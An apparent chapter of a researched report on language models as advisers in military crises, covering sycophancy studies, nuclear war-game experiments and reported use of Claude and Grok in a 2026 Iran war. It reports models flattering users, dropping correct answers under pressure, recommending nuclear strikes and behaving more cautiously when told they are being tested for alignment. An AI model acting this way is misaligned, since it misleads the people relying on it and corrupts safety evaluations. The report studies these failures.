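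The simplest challenge is "Are you sure?" In earlier studies that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises, this question led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that pressing a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more correct answers than stating it once.

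But a model that never changed its answer couldn't correct its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models. After each answer to a multiple-choice question, the user objected without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended on how much the model could write before it settled on a final answer. These are the figures for one model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 1,000 questions:

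| | Reply of about 70 words | Reply of up to about 770 words |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers it corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

The small loss with short replies could be due to chance, but the gain with long ones was statistically significant. The table also shows that a changed answer is weak evidence of a better one. Of the switches between right and wrong, only about 43% were improvements with short replies, compared with about 62% with long replies.

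Lee derives a rule for when a challenge helps. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, then accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. The challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76% and the model started at 66%, so the challenge helped. A model that started at 90% and changed its answers at the same rates would lose about eight percentage points of accuracy, because it would have more right answers to lose. A better model would probably change its answers at different rates, and Lee tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. For a forecast of war, nobody knows a, c or k, so the adviser can't tell whether her challenge made the answer better.

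A user would learn more by asking a specific question, such as "Does the ally's report rely on the same satellite pass?" This gives the model a fact to check and doesn't reveal which answer she wants. She could also ask in one session for the best case that an attack is coming and in another for the best case that it isn't, then compare the evidence.

Instructions help to some extent. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced this in every model but made their replies colder, a drawback that a defence ministry can easily accept. In Lee's experiment, however, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

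Strong evidence can also outweigh a user's wishes. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. This is useful if the source is genuine, but models would also favor a convincing forgery over the user.

Sycophantic advice may do less damage than these results suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or share money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI system. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and 102 other models given the same opening messages all favoured the user's side too. Yet the conversations brought participants with opposite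 leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the AI to push these participants further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the AI and allowed for its flattery. A version they instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed people's disagreements less, though it didn't widen them. An adviser who uses these systems every day may allow for flattery too. A minister who reads only her summary can't, because he doesn't know how she worded the question or which answer she was hoping for. Keeping her questions with the assessment would let someone else check the wording.

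### Explanations that persuade without helping

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model didn't help people do this. People who saw only an AI system's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations made people follow the predictions more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on correct ones. Their decisions didn't become more accurate, and their confidence didn't match their results any better. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower.

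*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite result for questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. People who saw the AI's probabilities instead of an explanation got 47.0% right, no better than with the answer alone. The AI was right only 60% of the time, so the explanations evidently helped people catch some of its mistakes. With explanations, people answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong.

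The difference may be due to what people could check. An LSAT question includes everything needed to judge its short argument, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. An explanation of why Moscow will attack refers to evidence that the reader may not have and intentions that nobody can see. The adviser can still check some parts of it, such as whether the conclusion follows from the cited reports or whether two of the reports describe the same event. Explanations are likely to help her judge those parts, but they are likely to persuade her of the rest without helping her judge it.

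Repetition can persuade people too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people noticed the consistency of a model's responses more readily than their correctness. An adviser who asks the same question three times and gets the same answer may feel reassured, although all three answers could rest on images from a single satellite pass. Inconsistent answers are more informative, since they at least show that the model's judgement isn't stable.

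Organisations can easily miss this problem in trials. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that if an AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything it writes will also be right most of the time. A ministry that tests explanations on routine questions could therefore mistake its staff's agreement for sound evaluation. To tell the two apart, the trial has to include a fair number of wrong answers.

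### The planning tool at Fort Leavenworth

Users may also not want to ask many questions. Müller and colleagues give the example of a US Army planning tool whose users preferred simple inputs to the richer ones available. They date the trial to 2003, the year Rasch, Kott and Forbus described it in *Incorporating AI into military decision making*. An earlier account by the same researchers, *AI on the Battlefield* (2002), says the army ran it in the 2000 fiscal year.

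Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part over three days at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. After four hours of training, four planned a brigade operation with the tool while the other four planned it by hand. The groups swapped the next day. An officer using the tool sketched a plan on a map and entered a written description of it. The software then worked out a detailed schedule, including which unit would do what, how the enemy might react, and the likely losses and use of supplies.

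The statement tool let officers build up their intentions in detail, but they "consistently looked and asked for one, simple way to enter the statement". That was reasonable for people planning under pressure, but software has to fill in whatever the user leaves out, so a user who enters less needs to ask more about the result. For example, if an officer enters "attack to delay the enemy" without saying for how long, the plan will depend on somebody's assumption about the length of the delay.

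The officers also had trouble reading the schedule, although it used a standard army format. Rasch and colleagues suggest that this format works well for recording one's own thinking but poorly for conveying someone else's, and the software's version was unusually long and detailed. The officers changed only 10% to 15% of its entries, which Rasch and colleagues take to mean that they agreed with the rest. But people who struggle to read a plan may also leave it alone because they haven't found its faults, and the trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

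The plans seem to have been sound. Their estimated duration and losses were close to those of the manual plans, and a larger experiment with independent judges later supported this result. The software also seemed likely to save several hours of work. The first experiment had only eight officers and two scenarios, so Rasch and colleagues didn't claim statistical significance.

The officers asked to be able to change an entry in the schedule and see the effect on the original sketch and statement, which the tool did not allow. This would have let them run a counterfactual test without studying a table of likelihood ratios. An adviser on Estonia could similarly use a button that removes the satellite pass and shows the new estimate.

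### When only minutes remain

A president with seven minutes to respond to a missile warning can't work through six questions, but staff can answer some of them long before a crisis. They can keep a single page beside the display that lists which sensors feed each estimate, what base rate the software uses and which mistakes it has made in tests. The Patriot crews in 2003 could have learned from such a page that their system sometimes misclassified aircraft.

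The answers to the remaining questions depend on the situation at the time: how old is the newest observation, does any source outside the system show the same thing, and would a real attack look like this? Officers asked the second during the false alarm of 1979, and Petrov asked the third in 1983. Müller and colleagues call checks like Petrov's "sanity checks" and warn that more automation could make them rarer. They suggest building separate software to compare a language model's output with established military, political and legal doctrine and quickly alert users when the two conflict. This software could catch an absurd recommendation in seconds, but an attack that broke with doctrine might also trigger an alert.

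Asking a language model "Are you sure?" is a poor use of the last few minutes before a decision, because a short reply gives it little room to find its own mistakes. Asking for a fuller justification may only produce a more persuasive one. If staff must question the model, they can ask for the time and source of each observation and check these by telephone.

Some questions will still be unanswered when time runs out, and the adviser should report these with the estimate. If she hasn't found out whether the ally's report relies on the same satellite pass, she can calculate the chance of attack for both cases in advance and tell the minister that it is 79% if the sources are independent and about 38% if they aren't.

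## What do language models advise in simulated crises?

There is no public record of what language models advise in real crises, so researchers invent crises and study what the models choose. These studies can't show whether the advice was good, because an invented crisis has no real outcome. They also go out of date quickly, since developers have already replaced many of the models tested.

### The first studies

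In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' responses.

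These studies used models that are now more than two years old, but two larger studies from 2026 found some of the same problems.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, loosely based the two countries on the Cold War superpowers, giving one more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

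On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

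Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). This may be slightly too high, because he counts every option from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the more severe options are only threats. A game also counts towards the 95% if a model takes just one such action in its many turns, so models used these options much less often than the figure suggests. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that they made up at most 11% of any model's actions.

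Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. Gemini chose this in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe nuclear option, and the simulation's accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. This rule gave each nuclear-level action, even a threat, a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe. It never made an action milder, so it pushed the results towards escalation.

Eight of the 30 options gave ground to the opponent, starting with a symbolic concession. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. Models sometimes fought less intensely, but the mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Their threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

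In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, then underestimated GPT-5.2's final move, which was far more extreme than its earlier ones. A model that forecasts a real adversary's behaviour, such as Moscow's, from past restraint could make the same mistake when the adversary's situation changes.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the one with more territory did. These are the results, leaving out the games that models played against themselves:

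| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Claude's most severe action in a typical game was a threat against the enemy's cities, whether or not there was a deadline. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior much more. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. When there was a deadline, it typically threatened cities or went further. A losing player with plenty of turns left can hope to recover, but a losing player who holds back on the last turn is certain to be defeated.

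Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. This is plausible, but GPT-5.2's 0% comes from only four games, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their government. Either message could have caused escalation even without a deadline.

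A third scenario, a race for rare minerals, gives better evidence because the country's survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 still went as far as tactical nuclear strikes, but the winner took all the minerals, which gave it another reason to escalate. Researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline to isolate the effect of time. Until they do, a defence ministry should test any model it plans to use under the deadlines it expects to face.

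### Did the games reward escalation?

Critics can reasonably object that Payne's games rewarded aggression. More forceful actions gained territory, and the scenarios included warnings that a country that backed down would lose its allies or encourage other challengers. Such rules usually make conceding a bad move, though it can be a good one in a real crisis. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

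Payne replies to a related objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to act out history. He notes that each model kept its own style whichever country it played, and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

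The rules therefore didn't force models to escalate. But all the models played under the same rules, which is an obvious possible reason that none of them ever made a concession. Payne suggests instead that training may make concessions unlikely, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Games where compromise could benefit both sides would help to settle this.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested what models do when they don't need nuclear weapons to win. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that had none. In one version, their side was far ahead and would win without a nuclear strike. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, still launched one in 79% to 100% of the runs in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched one.

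The prompt described an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians or morality. When Touchent asked about nuclear use directly, several models refused to answer. The high launch rates show how readily some models recommend mass killing when a prompt defines success as winning, but not how often they would recommend it to a government that described a real crisis.

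### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested language models on single decisions instead of whole games. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop other states from building them.

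In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers made versions of the scenarios by changing the countries and adding sentences. They gave each version to eight models, five times per model, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5 and GLM-4.7.

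Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% of ERNIE's escalation answers and 23% of GLM's, with the other models in between. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. In Payne's games, the older Claude Sonnet 4 had reached at least the level of a tactical nuclear strike 86% of the time. The two versions may behave differently, but the tasks also differ, because a player in a long game can escalate gradually and has an opponent to beat.

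All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek and 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed.

The models' answers varied, but they were not necessarily random. A model that gives its preferred answer 85% of the time would, when asked five times, give five identical answers only about 44% of the time. Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A ministry could lower the temperature to get steadier answers, but its advisers would then be less able to see how close the model had come to recommending something else.

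An adviser who asks a model a question only once can't know whether the answer is typical or rare. She should ask it several times in separate sessions and report how often each answer came up. But even complete agreement wouldn't show that the advice was sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

A model's restraint in a crisis may not carry over to other decisions. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

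### Changing the country, the framing or the language

Jensen and colleagues put different countries into the same scenarios, so they could measure how much the country affected the models' advice. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States.

Some of these differences could reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias. Such differences might even help an adviser predict North Korea's next move, but she couldn't tell from the percentages whether a model was drawing on knowledge of North Korea or on a stereotype.

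The wording of the scenario mattered less. In two added sentences, the researchers told the models that the state's survival was in danger and then raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the two sentences increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

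In May, Adl and Williams (2026) ran more than 3,600 games for *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, played governments and organisations in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt was framed around possible American coercion. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell almost to its original level. An official who prepares a prompt can therefore change the advice by choosing which true facts to emphasise.

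The language of the prompt can have a larger effect. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs when the two countries were evenly matched. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and 0% of Japanese runs. To check whether poor translation explained the gap, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

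The instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so one apparently neutral sentence can greatly change what a model advises. No language makes every model cautious. When its side was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and 100% of French runs. Allied governments using the same model in different languages could receive conflicting advice without knowing why.

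### What makes a model favour war

In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford ran a conjoint experiment, the method Lushenko used with military personnel, to find out which facts most affect a model's answers. He asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to order an intervention from 0 to 100 in five scenarios that resembled real or feared wars, such as the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine. He varied seven facts about each scenario and ran each of the 640 versions 100 times.

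The average score was 35. High public support at home raised it by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory by about 23. Consequences such as international condemnation, deaths and economic damage each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths having the smallest effect.

The model may have reacted less to civilian deaths than to military deaths partly because the scenarios varied civilian deaths less. Chupilkin compared at least 10,000 civilian deaths with at most 5,000, but at least 10,000 military deaths with at most 1,000.

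Chupilkin found broadly similar priorities in several other models, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to intervene when victory was more likely. The models' average willingness to intervene ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A government that switched models could therefore receive very different advice even if both models responded similarly to the facts.

In September 2026, Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* reported a simpler experiment on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had to decide whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. In half the runs, Chupilkin added a sentence at the start of the prompt to tell the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

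That sentence cut the models' average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 27 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which facts mattered. This table shows how strongly each one affected the score when it was high instead of low, after adjusting for the smaller spread of scores in the announced test:

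| Fact about the war | Ordinary prompt | Prompt announcing a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

With the ordinary prompt, the chance of success was the most important fact for 17 of the 20 models. When the prompt announced a test, civilian victims became the most important for 12 of them. The table shows that this happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success, while the weight they gave to civilian victims barely changed.

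The models may simply have responded to the sentence as a cue for the answer the user wanted, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that they were deceiving anyone. But a ministry that tells models they are being tested for safety could still get a falsely reassuring result, so it should also test them with prompts that look like ordinary work.

These are the newest models in any of the studies described here. None of the studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Their results can guide tests of newer models but can't replace those tests.

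### Choosing from a list

A real adviser can recommend talking to allies first, sending a private message or waiting for another satellite image. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their five options leave these out. They used fixed options so they could change one fact at a time and compare repeated answers directly. They also note that military planners often give leaders a few courses of action to choose from.

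To check whether the list of options had distorted the results, the researchers reran a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects, and proposed an alternative each time. The two specialists who had written the scenarios compared these 40 proposals with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one specialist thought the proposal was closest to the answer the model had usually given before. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

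This is a good defence of the overall percentages, but choosing from a list is still not the same as giving advice. Many of the proposals combined options or attached conditions to them. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed cooperating on certain conditions. "Cooperate if the other side accepts inspections" is very different advice from "cooperate".

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) think multiple-choice tests are misleading as measures of overall diplomatic judgement but can be useful for narrow tasks. For example, researchers could test whether a model notices that two reports rely on the same satellite pass, because that question has a correct answer. Such tests are rare. They screened nearly 80,000 research records and identified only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy.

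### Strategy or imitation

The models in Payne's simulations wrote about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, much as strategists do. Payne regards this as sophisticated reasoning. Some of these ideas were already in the prompts, although he says that the models raised them spontaneously. One scenario warned that backing down would damage the country's credibility, and Claude quoted an instruction saying that its opportunity might not come again.

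Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' escalation reflects their training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie therefore argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

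Payne partly agrees. He traces the models' abilities to human writing and wants researchers to compare how models and people behave before using models to study human crises. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he argues that the models' behaviour matters anyway, because they are starting to support human strategists.

He also gives evidence that the models' reasoning affected their choices. Each model wrote an assessment before choosing an action, and its next prompt included that assessment. But the experiments with planted hints showed that a model can write a reason first and not rely on it. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse, yet continued to hold back.

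Touchent's experiment is stronger evidence that the reasoning matters, because changing only the language of the reasoning changed the decision. It also supports the idea of imitation. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain this, but could not inspect the training data to check.

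These explanations are compatible, because a model could reason about a crisis and still take its assumptions from its training data. The danger for the adviser on Estonia is that a model may recommend a show of resolve because strategists have written so much about resolve.

### The memo on attacking Iran

Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, asked Claude for advice about a real war and describes the result in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*. He asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only material public by 26 February 2026. The memo was to cover what might happen if the United States joined Israel in an attack that began with the assassination of Iran's supreme leader.

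Claude answered in about four minutes. It gave a rapid political collapse in Iran a 10–15% chance, a long regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate with hardliners in control 35–45%. It rated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards very unlikely. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American and Gulf facilities, and that American and Israeli aims would diverge.

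The World Peace Foundation's memo, *Risks and Scenarios* (2026), is dated 26 February, two days before the war began. But de Waal requested it after the war had started, so Claude may have had information that no adviser had in February. De Waal checked that all the memo's sources were dated 26 February or earlier, which helps but can't rule this out.

One problem is that web pages change. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined searches for about 390 forecasting questions and found that date filters often let later information through. For example, a news page published on 20 February might include a paragraph added in March.

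A model may also have learned about later events in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether models could ignore such knowledge when told to. They still did better on questions about events they could have learned about, even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. A developer's stated training cut-off isn't a reliable safeguard either, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond it.

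A model's release date is more useful, because a model released before the war and not changed since can't have learned about the war in training. De Waal doesn't say which version of Claude he used, so his readers can't check this.

De Waal's question would have helped even a model with no knowledge of the war, because it specified an attack that began by killing the supreme leader. By 9 March, Ali Khamenei was dead and his son had succeeded him. In February, an adviser would have had to consider many possible operations, such as limited strikes on nuclear sites. The question also asked specifically for risks and Iranian retaliation, which may help to explain why the memo emphasises the war's downsides.

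A fair test would record a model's forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. It would cover many crises, including some that ended peacefully, because a single war can't show whether a 10–15% estimate was well calibrated. De Waal's experiment shows that Claude could quickly write a plausible memo, but it is almost no evidence that Claude could have foreseen the war's results.

One of the main conclusions in Claude's memo, that Iran's government was unlikely to fall, didn't require hindsight. In February, before the war, the president's own analysts at the US National Intelligence Council had concluded, without Claude's memo, that American military intervention was unlikely to lead to regime change, according to two people who spoke to Price and Jalonick (2026) of the Associated Press.

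## What did the first days of the 2026 Iran war show?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces planned their strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which was running Anthropic's AI model Claude. AI could have influenced President Trump's decision to attack, helped officers plan and time the attack, or helped them choose targets. There is good evidence about AI's role in choosing targets, some about its role in planning, and almost none about its role in the decision to attack.

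### The weeks before the attack

The crisis began in early January, the same month American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In mid-February, Iran's Revolutionary Guards held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the strait.

On 23 February, Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026) reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had been warning Trump about a long entanglement. Two sources said Caine also saw a greater risk of American casualties than in Venezuela. Others disputed that he was sceptical, and one described him instead as "clear-eyed and realistic". Vice President Vance had raised similar concerns, while Senator Lindsey Graham and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were urging Trump to strike. *Trump denies top US officer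 warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) reported that Trump denied the reports about Caine the same day and said the United States would "easily" beat Iran.

Axios published its account five days before the war, so its sources couldn't have adjusted their stories to fit the outcome. Later accounts are more specific, but their sources could have done so. In mid-March, after Iran had closed the strait, the Wall Street Journal reported that Caine had told Trump in several briefings to expect the closure. Trump acknowledged the risk but thought Iran would probably give in first, according to Newser's *Top General Warned of Strait Closure Before War* (2026).

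In August the Journal described an Oval Office meeting between Trump and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarises what she reportedly told him: killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government keener on nuclear weapons, and Iran might close the strait and attack American forces. The Journal also reported that Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeatedly assured Trump that they could manage any complications. Caine may well have given both warnings and assurances. If so, a president inclined to attack could have treated the assurances as an answer to the warnings.

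American officials had also rehearsed this war for years. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) recounts that former participants told the New York Times their war games kept ending with Iran closing the strait. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump knew Iran would try to close it and that American forces had destroyed more than 40 mine-laying vessels. But Iran relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, while the planners had concentrated on mines. Without relying on mines, Iran could keep its own tankers sailing, which some officials had assumed would be impossible.

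The officials who doubted the warnings had some precedent for their doubts. Iran had backed down in 2011 after President Obama threatened a severe response, and it left the strait open after American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. This time the attackers killed Iran's leader and called for its government to fall, so Iran had much less reason to hold back. A forecasting model trained on Iran's earlier threats could easily have made the same mistake as the officials.

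### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February, the day before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The administration called the company a "supply chain risk" because of its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military still used Anthropic's Claude in the attack to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

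The order could not take effect immediately because Claude was part of a larger system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Palantir's platform had included Claude since late 2024, and the administration was still replacing it on 11 March. Removing it just before an attack would have meant changing the tools officers had been planning with, or doing without some of them.

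Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its lawyers pointed out that the Pentagon had reportedly gone to war with the "very same tools" within hours of acting against the company. This is much better evidence that the military had become dependent on a model it could not quickly replace than that the government was wrong to call the company a security risk. Officers could have believed that Claude was a risk and still thought it safer to keep it for a few weeks than to remove it that night.

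It also shows how little control a developer may have over a model once a government has installed it on classified networks. The reported uses did not clearly break either of Anthropic's two limits, since officers still had to approve targets. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the war's most notorious strike, on a school in Minab.

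The war involved xAI's Grok model as well as Claude. In a federal lawsuit about an xAI data centre, the government said it had used Grok for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

### A thousand targets in a day

At Palantir's conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven worked. It combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Once an officer had picked a target, it identified the American unit best placed to strike and proposed a route and weapons. Given the venue, Stanley was unlikely to dwell on what went wrong. Klare adds that Maven could review damage reports afterwards and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

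Even before the war, while officers were preparing for a possible attack, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Two people familiar with the system told the Post that combining Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

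This is fairly strong evidence that AI helped with planning, but not that it chose the date. The known influences on timing were diplomatic. Axios reported that Trump had been leaning towards a strike for several days but had given his envoys more time, with talks due in Geneva on 26 February.

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to choose targets at that speed because the forces were carrying out a prepared plan. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) already kept a database of thousands of possible targets, and the Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Planners added hundreds more locations in the final weeks before the war.

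The need for new targets grew as the war continued. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war as head of US Central Command, said people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Normally, legal advisers review each target and a three-star commander approves it.

Accounts of Claude's part in choosing targets differ. Officials told the New York Times that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to find "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list potential targets, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Even software that only finds points of interest could still influence which targets are chosen. If it ranks 3,000 of them and officers have time to examine only the first 1,000,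 the ranking determines which ones they consider, even if a person approves every strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were hurrying there to take their children home. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. O'Connor gives a lower toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, but doesn't name a source.

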